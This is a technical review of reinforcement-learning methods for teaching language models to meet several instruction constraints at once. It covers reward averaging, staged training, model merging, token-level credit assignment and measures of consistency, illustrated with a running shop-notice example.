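In their measurements on groups of 16 responses from an untrained model, the weighted average had a variance of 0.10, while the individual classes had variances of 0.16 to 0.20. They argue that the lower variance makes strong responses harder to distinguish from mediocre ones.

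Averaging the constraint scores instead of summing them lowers the reward's variance, but it doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. For the four shop notices, the average of the three scores has a variance of 0.028, much lower than that of any single constraint (0.19, 0.19 and 0.25), but it gives the same advantages as the sum, whose variance is 0.25. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lower variance does lead to smaller updates, but a developer can correct this by multiplying the reward by a constant.

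The argument for training constraints one at a time still holds when summed rewards tie, because no division can separate equal totals. If two short notices state the deadline but use a forbidden exclamation mark, and two do neither, all four get the same total and the model learns nothing from them. A stage that rewards only stating the deadline gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the other two −1.

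But training on one constraint can also create ties. Suppose a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others. In groups of eight, all the responses tie on a single constraint in 43% of groups, but on the sum of the three in only 8%. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *SMOPD* that when a reward rarely varies, normalising its channel can't create a signal where every response has the same score. Lan and colleagues' classes often contain several criteria, so responses should tie on them less often than on single constraints.

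### A stage that rewards only the deadline

In a stage that rewards only constraint B, GRPO gives y1 an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three notices −0.58. Training reinforces every token of y1, including the exclamation mark, and makes y2 less likely, even though y2 meets both of the other constraints. A later stage on constraint C gives y1 an advantage of −1, so training makes both the exclamation mark and the sentence that states the deadline less likely.

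Adding each notice's advantages over the three stages gives +1.31, +1.00, −1.00 and −1.31, exactly the same totals as per-channel normalisation. If the model barely changed between stages, alternation would therefore amount to per-channel normalisation spread over time. A baseline that rescales the five class rewards and trains on all of them together is therefore also missing. Lan and colleagues say that conventional multi-objective methods can't be applied directly to rubrics that vary by prompt, but their five classes remove that obstacle.

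However, each stage has 125 batches with four updates per batch, so the model can change a lot before training on the next class begins. If notices that state the deadline also tend to end with an exclamation mark, the stage on B makes both more common. When the stage on C begins, there may be few notices without an exclamation mark left to reinforce.

### Do later stages undo earlier ones?

Lan and colleagues report overall scores, not the score on each class after each stage, so their results don't show how much the model forgets. The clearest numbers come from developers who train broader skills in sequence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning first on human preferences, then on instructions checked by code, then on mathematics and programming. ArenaHard measures how well responses match human preferences.

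| After training on | ArenaHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Human preferences | 89.9 | 45.5 |
| Code-checked instructions | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 |

Preference training lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.8 points. The next stage raised it by more than that but lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.6 points, and the last two stages changed both scores only slightly. *Nemotron-Cascade* predicts forgetting when the rewards of two stages conflict sharply, especially if their prompts are similar. Constraints from one instruction share a prompt, so differences between prompts can't keep them from interfering. Whether they interfere depends on whether meeting one makes another harder to meet.

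The reward in the third row also combined instruction checking with the earlier preference goal. Training with an instruction checker alone had damaged the preference results, since a badly written summary can still be under 300 words. The developers therefore added a preference score to the reward for every response that passed the check.

The order of training also matters, but the best order doesn't seem to carry over between models. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports much worse results on a related model when instruction training came before preference training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) nevertheless puts instruction training first, because its newer preference training hardly affects instruction following.

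Lan and colleagues choose the order of the classes during training. Before each stage, they train a separate copy of the model on each class, using a small share of the data. They then train on the class whose copy scored best, using all the data. With the 4-billion-parameter model, five random orders averaged 0.712. The search reached 0.718 with 10% of the data, 0.738 with 20% and 0.746 with 30%.

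All three searches ended up using every class three times over 15 stages, so they changed only the order. A random order scores 0.022 higher than the weighted average, and the best search adds another 0.034. But testing five classes with 30% of the data multiplies GPU time by 2.5, and the weighted average got no comparable tuning. The description of the search also omits which prompts were used to compare the copies. If they were the test prompts, the reported scores are too optimistic.

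In their fiction experiments, Motwani and colleagues keep the earlier criteria in the reward when they add a new one, which should limit forgetting. Removing the half weight for the newest criterion lowered the win rate on FictionBench only from 73.9% to 72.1%. Across three random orders of the criteria, the win rates on FictionBench were 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, which supports their conclusion that performance stays strong across orders. On a second writing benchmark, the win rates were 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, so one order did little better than the untrained model.

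Limiting how far the model drifts might reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and that the amount of forgetting closely tracks this drift, measured as KL divergence. But a penalty on drift can prevent learning. When Motwani and colleagues added one, their model's win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 50.5%.

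### One model per reward

A developer can avoid forgetting between stages by training a separate model on each reward and merging the models afterwards. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges them by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the model trained on reward $k$, and all the models start from the same initial model. The developer can choose the coefficients $\lambda_k$ after training, so the shop owner could put more emphasis on the deadline without another training run. However, averaging the parameters doesn't average the behavior in any simple way. Because each model trains on a single reward, training never rewards a notice specifically for meeting two constraints at once.

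More recent work often merges models by *distillation*, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that one or more teachers assign to each token. *GLM-5* (2026) uses distillation as a final stage to recover skills that earlier stages eroded, with checkpoints from those stages as teachers. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. The method can also be fast. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while preference training reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

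In these three systems, each prompt belongs to one domain and has one teacher. That doesn't work when a prompt has several constraints. Wang and colleagues instead average the teachers' probabilities at every token and train the student to match the average. They also keep an equally weighted GDPO reward so the student still trains on the full task.

The experiment used tool calling, with a graded reward for accuracy and a yes/no reward for format. One teacher gave 90% of the weight to accuracy, and the other 90% to format. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 80 test prompts and on API-Bank, a separate tool-use benchmark.

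| Training | Accuracy reward (maximum 3) | Correct format | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| Format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 80.2% |
| Merged student | 1.765 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

On the 80 prompts, merging added nothing, because the format teacher already matched the student on format and was slightly more accurate. A different fixed weighting would have been enough. The evidence for merging is stronger on API-Bank, where the student beat both teachers and GDPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the student scored 77.4%, which was above GDPO (76.4%) but slightly below the format teacher (77.9%).

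Averaging probabilities also tends to produce compromises. Suppose the deadline teacher ends half its notices with an exclamation mark and the punctuation teacher never does. The average gives the exclamation mark a 25% probability at the end of a notice, although the shop owner wants zero. The student has to learn from the GDPO reward to eliminate the remaining exclamation marks.

### Combining gradients instead of scores

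Another option is to compute a separate gradient for each constraint and then combine them. Lan and colleagues mention a 2025 method, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization, that rescales each objective's gradient during training. Wang and colleagues describe another, DVAO, that weights each reward according to the size of its gradient.

This is closer to weighting the rewards than it sounds. Before clipping, and leaving out length factors, the gradient for constraint $k$ is $g_k = \sum_i A_{ik}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, where $A_{ik}$ is response $i$'s advantage on that constraint. A weighted sum of the gradients is therefore

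$$\sum_k w_k g_k = \sum_i \Big(\sum_k w_k A_{ik}\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the gradient that the same weights on the advantages would give. The same is true of methods that remove the part of one gradient that points against another, provided they treat each gradient as a single vector, because the result is still a weighted sum of the originals. The gradients can help in choosing the weights because they show which constraints pull the parameters in opposite directions, which the scores alone don't show. But in the group where the deadline and the exclamation mark always appear together, $g_B$ and $g_C$ are exact opposites, so no weighted sum of them can teach the model both constraints.

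### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict with Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), which pairs failed responses with shortened instructions. HiR trains on both versions of the request, so y1 gets a reward of 0 with the ban on exclamation marks and 1 without it. HiR therefore never rewards an exclamation mark when the instruction forbids it, whereas a stage that rewards only the deadline can.

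For each instruction, the procedure is:

1. Sample six responses and check every constraint.
2. Choose two of the failed responses, sampling more if fewer than two failed.
3. Delete from the instruction the constraints that each chosen response missed.
4. Train on the six original pairs and the two rewritten ones with an all-or-nothing reward.

The choice in step 2 depends on a score that changes during training. At step $s$, it is

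$$F(y) = H(y) + 2(1.05)^s \cdot \frac{\text{constraints met}}{\text{constraints in total}}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, summed over the response. It is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens. The aim is to favor variety early on and nearly complete responses later. As written, the formula also favors long responses at first, because $H$ grows with every token while the other term starts out no higher than 2. By step 100, the other term can reach 263.

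Zhang and colleagues trained on about 17,000 instructions with at least five constraints each. The table gives prompt-level accuracy, averaged here over their seven instruction-following benchmarks. "Random replay" means relabelling failed responses chosen at random.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
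| Fraction of constraints met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Random replay | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| HiR | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

HiR beat both ordinary rewards on every benchmark with every model, and random replay alone gave at least half of HiR's gain over the fraction reward. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the ordinary runs sampled eight responses per instruction and HiR usually sampled six and reused two. Each benchmark result is an average of five evaluations, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and testing, so some of the gain on those constraints may come from learning to produce responses that DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly.

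The model wrote the reused response y1 in reply to the full request, but training adjusts the probability of y1 under the shorter one. The ratio in the objective therefore doesn't start at 1, and clipping discards more tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw more clipping with HiR, though training was still more efficient than with the fraction reward.

Relabelling depends on correct verdicts for each constraint. If the judge wrongly accepts "refund deadlines apply" in y3, the rewritten instruction keeps the deadline requirement, and training rewards a notice that doesn't give a deadline. Relabelling also can't teach a constraint that no response meets, because it deletes that constraint from every rewritten instruction.

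## Can feedback on a constraint reach the words that met or broke it?

With rescaling, gates, multipliers or alternation, a notice still has only one advantage at a time, and it applies to every word. GRPO therefore still reinforces the exclamation mark in y1 as strongly as the refund deadline. The training algorithm has to give different words different credit to reinforce the deadline and suppress the exclamation mark in the same update.

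### Rewards for single sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, split feedback by type of error and by place. They asked people to mark errors in answers to factual questions, then trained three reward models. One scored each clause for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. If reward model $k$ gives segment $j$ a score of $R_{kj}$, and that segment ends at token $T_{kj}$, the reward at token $t$ is

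$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_{kj})\, w_k R_{kj}$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each score arrives at the last token of its segment. They trained with PPO, where a token's advantage depends only on the rewards from that token onward. A false third sentence therefore counts against the words up to its end, but not against the fourth sentence.

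Their cleanest test rewarded the model only for avoiding toxic text. In one run the model received one reward at the end of the text, and in the other it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the change that sentence made to a toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the end reward, apart from a constant, so the runs differed only in where the reward arrived. Toxicity (the worst of four samples, averaged over prompts) fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence.

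On question answering, training with the three reward models beat training on overall preferences in every error category. But each model covers one type of error chosen in advance, so the shop owner's refund deadline would need its own annotations and reward model. People also often disagreed about where an error began and ended. More recent methods keep the checker's result for the whole response and find the relevant words in a separate step.

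### A signed credit for each criterion

Zhu and colleagues use the model they are training to find the words. Their method, CoCA, processes each response as follows:

1. Compute the response's credit on each criterion by subtracting the group mean. For y1 these are the credits worked out earlier: +0.25 for length, +0.75 for the deadline and −0.50 for the exclamation mark.
2. Select the two criteria with the largest credits, ignoring the sign. For y1 these are the deadline and the exclamation mark.
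3. For each selected criterion, run the model over the finished response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the criterion added to it. At every position, measure how much the prediction for the next token changes.
4. Turn the changes into weights that average 1 over the response, and multiply the criterion's credit by them.
5. At each token, add up the credits for all the criteria.

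The measure in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of predicted probabilities and $m$ is their average, then

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and at most 0.69. Suppose the model gave the exclamation mark in y1 a probability of 70% and a full stop 30%, and adding the ban changes these to 5% and 95%. The divergence is then 0.257.

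For a response with $T$ tokens, the weights and the final advantage of token $t$ are

$$\omega_{k,t} = T\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{k,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{k,u}}}, \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_k A_k\,\omega_{k,t}$$

where $A_k$ is the response's credit on criterion $k$. Unselected criteria have a weight of 1 everywhere. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the credit on fewer tokens, and Zhu and colleagues use 5 for medicine and 3 for science.

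Suppose y1 has 50 tokens, ten of which state the deadline, and that adding the deadline constraint changes the predictions for those ten by 0.2 each. If nothing else changes and $\beta$ is 5, the credits are:

| Part of y1 | A: length | B: deadline | C: no exclamation mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline (10 tokens) | +0.25 | +1.52 | −0.48 | +1.29 |
| Exclamation mark (1 token) | +0.25 | +0.56 | −1.72 | −0.91 |
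| Everything else (39 tokens) | +0.25 | +0.56 | −0.48 | +0.33 |

The average over the 50 tokens is still +0.50, but training now suppresses the exclamation mark and reinforces the deadline more strongly than before.

CoCA uses only the size of the change in prediction and takes the sign from the judge's verdict. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate its own predictions when it can see the rubric, the model got worse. They show that imitating a better model can lower the reward at first. Suppose three possible words earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student picks them with probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and the teacher with 30%, 5% and 65%. The teacher's average reward is higher (0.325 against 0.275), but a small step toward the teacher takes probability from the 0.5 word and gives most of it to the 0 word.

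### Results on medical and scientific questions

Zhu and colleagues trained separate Qwen3-8B models for medicine and science, each for 400 steps. Each training set had about 18,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. The main baseline used the same criteria and judge but gave every token in a response equal credit, as in Rubrics as Rewards. The scores below are averages over four medical and three scientific benchmarks.

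| Training | Medicine | Science | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 56.0% | 55.3% |
| Imitating predictions made with the rubric | 48.3% | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Rubric reward, equal credit | 60.4% | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| CoCA | 65.9% | 62.7% | 64.5% |

The 4.2-point gain is much larger than the variation between training runs, since the average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 over three seeds. The gain was smaller, at 3.4 points, when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the same responses. With other starting models, it was 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 for Olmo3-7B.

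The comparison is unusually well controlled, because both runs give each response the same total credit and differ only in which tokens receive it. But CoCA's medical responses became much longer than the baseline's, and since rubrics mostly reward content, the extra length may explain part of the gain in medicine. It can't explain the gain in science, where CoCA's responses were shorter in the second half of training.

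Zhu and colleagues also compared each trained model with the starting model on the same test questions, one criterion at a time.

| Domain and training | Unmet criteria fixed | Met criteria lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, equal credit | 36.7% | 10.8% |
| Medicine, CoCA | 46.3% | 8.6% |
| Science, equal credit | 26.5% | 9.5% |
| Science, CoCA | 32.0% | 7.6% |

CoCA fixed more failures and lost about a fifth fewer successes. This is expected, because the total advantage conflicted with at least one criterion's credit in about half of the responses. Some losses would occur even without training, because two responses from the same model can differ by chance. Comparing two samples from the starting model would show how many of the 8.6% are real regressions.

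### One pattern of credit, or one for each constraint?

A developer can also give words different amounts of credit without keeping the constraints separate. *CoRT*, a method from July 2026, computes each token's likelihood with and without the whole list of criteria, converts the changes into positive weights, and multiplies the response's single advantage by them. For y1, every token would still have a positive advantage, so training would still reinforce the exclamation mark. When the constraints' credits cancel to zero, every token's advantage is also zero.

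*CoRT* reports an average gain of 4.4 points over GRPO with the same rewards, but later comparisons found little or no gain. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, CoRT scored 60.7%, only 0.4 points above equal credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoRT did slightly worse than GRPO on average when used to train two models to follow instructions. Both teams were comparing CoRT with their own methods, so they may have put less effort into tuning it.

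Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, is similar to CoCA but starts from GDPO's rescaled channels. For instructions, it removes one constraint at a time from the prompt and finds the relevant words from how the model's predictions change. It spreads half of each channel's advantage evenly across the words and distributes the other half according to those changes. Both teams also tested using one pattern of weights for all the rewards, and placing the weights on random words. The table's second column gives a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at writing database queries.

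| How the credit falls on tokens | CoCA, seven benchmarks | MRTPO, database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 60.3% | 71.55% |
| One pattern shared by all rewards | 61.7% | 72.56% |
| A separate pattern for each reward | 64.5% | 73.15% |
| Separate patterns, positions shuffled | 53.1% | 71.03% |

A shared pattern gave a third of CoCA's gain but nearly two thirds of MRTPO's. The rest, 2.8 points for CoCA and 0.6 for MRTPO, is the best available estimate of what separate channels add at this stage. The database queries had only three rewards, which were closely related because a query that doesn't run can't return the right result. Separate patterns may matter more when the criteria concern different parts of a response.

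Shuffling lowered CoCA's score by 11.4 points, to below the model's starting score of 55.3%. That drop overstates the benefit of finding the right words, because it includes the harm from rewarding and punishing the wrong ones. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which trains a second model to mark the relevant words, reports a similar result. With random weights, Qwen3-4B's prompt-level accuracy on IFEval was 70.4%, compared with 83.0% with equal credit and 83.4% before training. Shuffling hurt MRTPO much less, possibly because MRTPO spreads half the credit evenly and caps the rest.

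The MRTPO experiments are also closer to the shop owner's problem, because Zhai and colleagues trained the models on instructions with five to thirteen constraints checked by code. Prompt-level accuracy on IFBench was higher with MRTPO than with GDPO, by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. On IFEval, the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points for both models. On MulDimIF, MRTPO scored 2.5 points higher than GDPO with Qwen3-4B but 1.8 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. On tool calling, MRTPO mainly helped models learn faster. After ten training steps, 97% of the smaller model's outputs had the required format, compared with 2% for GDPO, but the final accuracies were close.

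### How well can a model find the words?

Zhu and colleagues checked CoCA's weights against annotations by GPT-6 Astra, which marked the words relevant to a criterion in 1,000 pairs of criteria and responses. The average divergence was higher on the marked words than on the other words in 98.8% of pairs. But it was at least twice as high in only 47.0% of medical pairs and 61.6% of scientific pairs, so a lot of credit still goes to the other words.

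They also prove that CoCA puts less credit on irrelevant words than an even spread does, provided that

$$0 < \beta < \frac{8\Delta}{b^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the average divergence on relevant words and on the others, and $b$ is the range of divergences in the response. With $\beta = 5$ and $b = 0.5$, the guarantee applies only if $\Delta$ exceeds 0.16, so a positive gap isn't enough.

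For constraints checked by code, Zhai and colleagues could compare the weights with the part of the response that the code checks. When a response met a constraint, about 30% of the measured change fell on that part, which made up about a tenth of the tokens. The change was more concentrated for a required closing phrase, with 40% of it on 4% of the tokens. For bullet points, Qwen2.5-7B's changes were no more concentrated on the checked part than if they had been spread evenly across the response.

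CoCA's results also depend on how the change is measured. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the change in log-probability of the word actually written, CoCA's average fell to 54.2%, far below equal credit. Another common measure, forward KL divergence, gave 59.2%. Neither measure has an upper limit, so with the same $\beta$ they can produce much more extreme weights. Retuning $\beta$ for each measure might narrow the gap.

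Some evidence also counts against the assumption that the words whose predictions change most deserve the most credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found that in mathematical reasoning, information about the outcome often changes predictions most on surface wording that the model could replace with an equivalent. Its method therefore gives such words less credit, and it outperformed GRPO. On medical questions, *CriPO* (2026) found that a related procedure picks out formatting and connecting words as well as facts and numbers.

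These findings may be compatible with CoCA's results. A ban on exclamation marks concerns surface wording, so the word whose prediction changes is the one at fault. But the correctness of a mathematical answer depends on the whole argument, and a reworded sentence may have nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. If so, this kind of credit assignment should work better for constraints on particular content or form than for correctness.

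Crediting the right words doesn't help if the judge's verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts "refund deadlines apply" in y3 as a statement of the deadline, though the phrase doesn't give one. Equal credit spreads the mistaken reward over the whole notice, whereas CoCA would probably concentrate it on that phrase, because the deadline constraint changes the predictions there. The model might then learn the judge's error faster.

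### Constraints with no particular place

*Rubrics to Tokens* uses a strong language model to label which words are relevant to each constraint, then trains a smaller model to predict those labels. If a constraint applies to the whole response, as a word limit or a friendly tone does, every word counts as relevant. If a required element is missing, or a forbidden one is correctly absent, no word counts as relevant.

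The method multiplies each token's predicted relevance by +1 if the response meets constraint $k$ and by −1 if it doesn't. Call the result $r_{k,t}$. The token's advantage is then

$$\hat A_t = A + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{r_{k,t} - \operatorname{mean}_t(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}_t(r_k)}$$

where $A$ is the response's ordinary advantage and the mean and standard deviation are taken over its own tokens. If every word is equally relevant, the added term is zero, so the word limit affects training only through $A$.

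For the 50-token version of y1, with perfect labels and $A = +1$, this gives advantages of +1.36 for the deadline, −0.25 for the exclamation mark and +0.94 for everything else. The method averages over constraints, so each one has less influence on its own words as the list grows. If the instruction had seven more constraints that applied to the whole response and that all four notices met, the exclamation mark's advantage would be about +0.6. Even so, the method beat the strongest response-level baselines by an average of 2.5 points in prompt-level accuracy.

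Omissions are harder to trace to particular words. Three of the four notices don't state the deadline, so they contain no words to penalize for it. Wu and colleagues scored missing information only for the whole answer, and *Rubrics to Tokens* leaves it to the ordinary advantage. Replaying the response can do a little more. Zhai and colleagues found that when a response breaks a constraint, the changes in prediction shift to where the missing content should have been, such as the first token when the opening quotation mark is missing. Lowering the probability of the word written there leaves more probability for other words, but doesn't show the model which one to write. The model still needs a notice like y1 in the group to learn how to state the deadline.

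Zhai and colleagues say their method can't trace response length to particular words, and they spread length rewards evenly over the response. This seems right for an overlong notice, because no single word makes it too long. But an even penalty on y4 also falls on its correct punctuation. For length, then, keeping a separate channel to the end gains nothing over adding the length reward to the response's total.

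Even constraints with an obvious location can depend on earlier words. If y1 opens its last sentence with "Great news", an exclamation mark becomes likely, but most of the penalty falls on the mark. This may be one reason CoCA did worse when $\beta$ was too large. Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong concentration gives too little weight to other words needed to meet a criterion.

### The extra computation

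Replaying a response takes little time compared with writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. CoCA lengthened each training step by 3.8%, from 336 seconds to 349. Most of each step went to writing and judging responses. In medicine, CoCA passed the baseline's best validation score after 12 hours, while the baseline took 35 hours to reach it. Limiting the replays to two criteria helps keep the added time down, and using every criterion added only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

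MRTPO's steps took 10% to 20% longer than GDPO's. MRTPO skips any reward that is the same for the whole group, since the advantage for that reward is zero. *Rubrics to Tokens* used 8.5% more computing time during reinforcement learning, but that figure excludes labelling about 63,000 examples and training the model that marks the words.

### Steps and code instead of words

For an agent that searches the web or runs programs, a whole step may be a better unit of credit than a word. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), Zhu and colleagues study research agents that take many turns before they answer. The usual rubric reward depends only on the final answer, so a useful search and a wasted one in the same attempt get the same credit. They cite other work that ties rubric items to reasoning steps or to parts of a program, including *Step-Wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* and *Rubric-to-Code Credit Assignment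 for Reinforcement Learning*, both from 2026. They object that such methods need either explicit information about which part each item concerns or a separately trained model to find that part.

*Using Experience Twice* (2026) avoids that requirement by replaying an agent's whole attempt with a selected set of rubrics about the process. If $\Delta_t$ is the resulting change in the log-probability of token $t$, its advantage is

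$$\hat A_t = A + \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The method applies this only to tokens that the agent wrote, and ignores the text that came back from its tools. Unlike CoCA, it takes the sign of the correction from the model's own predictions, so it can reward a token for looking right in an attempt that broke the rule. Zhu and colleagues found that imitating rubric-informed predictions pushed against the judge's verdicts in about half of the cases they measured. Rubrics chosen for a particular attempt may be a better guide, but the correction is still safest when $\alpha$ is small enough for the outcome to decide the sign.

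## Do separate rewards make models follow instructions more consistently?

The shop owner needs a usable notice every time, and a model's average score doesn't show how often it provides one. "Consistent" can mean at least five things:

- *Joint success*: a single response meets every constraint in the prompt. Prompt-level accuracy measures this.
- *Repeatability*: the model succeeds on every try when it gets the same prompt several times.
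- *Robustness to wording*: the model still succeeds when someone phrases the request differently.
- *Stability across training runs*: repeating the training with another random seed produces a model that does about as well.
- *Retention*: training doesn't make the model fail constraints that it used to meet.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the earlier example, a model that met each of five independent constraints 90% of the time met all five in 59% of responses. It would do so in four tries out of four only 12% of the time:

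$$(0.9^5)^4 \approx 0.59^4 \approx 0.12$$

### Repeated tries and reworded prompts

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a response to prompt $i$ meets every constraint. Prompt-level accuracy estimates the average of $p_i$, but the chance of succeeding in all $k$ tries is the average of $p_i^k$, which depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. For example, a model with 59% prompt-level accuracy should succeed in all four tries on 12% of prompts if $p_i$ is 59% for every prompt, but on 59% of prompts if it always succeeds on those and never on the rest.

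Researchers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of it from $C$ successes in $N$ tries, and the same counting gives an estimate for all $k$ tries:

$$\text{at least one} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{all} = \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

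If a model succeeds in 12 of 16 tries and four of those tries are picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeded is over 99.9%, but the chance that all four did is 27%. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) shows how common such mixed results can be. Before reinforcement learning, a model passed 61% of 100 planning tasks in all ten samples, 36% in only some and 3% in none.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still follow instructions when a prompt changes slightly. They wrote nine variants of each prompt in IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless extra constraint, and three change a detail such as the word limit. A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the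 original prompts and 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Some of this drop is expected because a group of ten prompts gives the model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5's failures were independent, it would pass only 66% of the groups, so its failures must cluster on certain prompts. Rephrasing alone caused a smaller drop, and GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time. But the ranking of models also changed, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th to 7th among the open models, so ordinary accuracy isn't enough to determine which model is more robust.

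### What the benchmarks count

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, defines both prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. Its instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, but Zhang and colleagues use the same term for the share of prompts whose constraints are all met. A gain in "instruction-level accuracy" can therefore mean that a model meets more individual constraints or that it meets every constraint in more prompts.

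IFEval is a fairly weak test of whether a model can meet several constraints at once, because more than half of its prompts have only one. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) counts 305 of IFEval's 541 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, would meet all the constraints on 85% of these prompts, compared with 59% of prompts with five constraints.

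*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two later, harder benchmarks. IFBench has 58 types of code-checked constraint, compared with 25 in IFEval. FollowBench increases the difficulty in steps and uses a language model to judge constraints that code can't check, such as style.

### Paunova's four reward heads

The study that addresses the question most directly is *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025). It divides the requirements of an instruction into four aspects: correctness, structure, format, and a "meta" aspect that covers safety, tone and audience. Three annotators labelled 180,000 pairs, saying which response was better on each aspect. Paunova then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$. A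 small *head* for each aspect converts $h$ into a score:

$$R_i = W_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A hierarchical rule combines the four scores. If $R_{\text{meta}}$ is below 0.7, the reward is −5, which acts as a safety gate. Otherwise the reward is

$$R = \big(w_{\text{sem}} R_{\text{sem}} + w_{\text{struct}} R_{\text{struct}}\big)\big(0.8 + 0.2\, w_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{fmt}}\big)$$

where "sem" stands for correctness. A separate model predicts the weights from the prompt. Another detects conflicting requests, such as "be concise but comprehensive", and shifts weight toward correctness. PPO then trains the language model on $R$.

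The table gives prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. "Best of 16" means writing 16 responses and keeping the one that ranks highest.

| Method | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.4% |
| PPO with a single reward model | 41.2% |
| DPO | 46.8% |
| Best of 16 | 52.3% |
| Four heads, added linearly | 58.7% |
| With the hierarchical rule | 64.3% |
| With predicted weights | 69.1% |
| With conflict detection (full method) | 73.8% |

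The full method beat the single reward model by 32.6 points. It also scored 15.6 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 11.1 points higher on a programming benchmark. Paunova attributes 54% of the 32.6-point gain to the four heads alone.

### Why the 32.6 points don't isolate the split

In every version, PPO still receives one number per response. When the heads are added with fixed weights, even the reward model is no different in form from one with a single head:

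$$\sum_i w_i R_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i W_i\Big)\cdot h + \sum_i w_i b_i$$

The right-hand side is one head on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The policy therefore didn't receive separate rewards, so they can't explain the first 17.5 points. Those points may come from the aspect labels, which took three times as long to collect as overall preferences and could have given the reward model more information. Paunova doesn't say whether the single reward model was trained on the same pairs. The runs also differed in computing time, with 530 GPU-hours listed for PPO with the full method and 380 for standard training.

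Paunova's explanation of the gain has the same problem. Paunova argues that if only the format fails, the gradient flows mainly through the format head, but PPO, like GRPO, never differentiates the reward.

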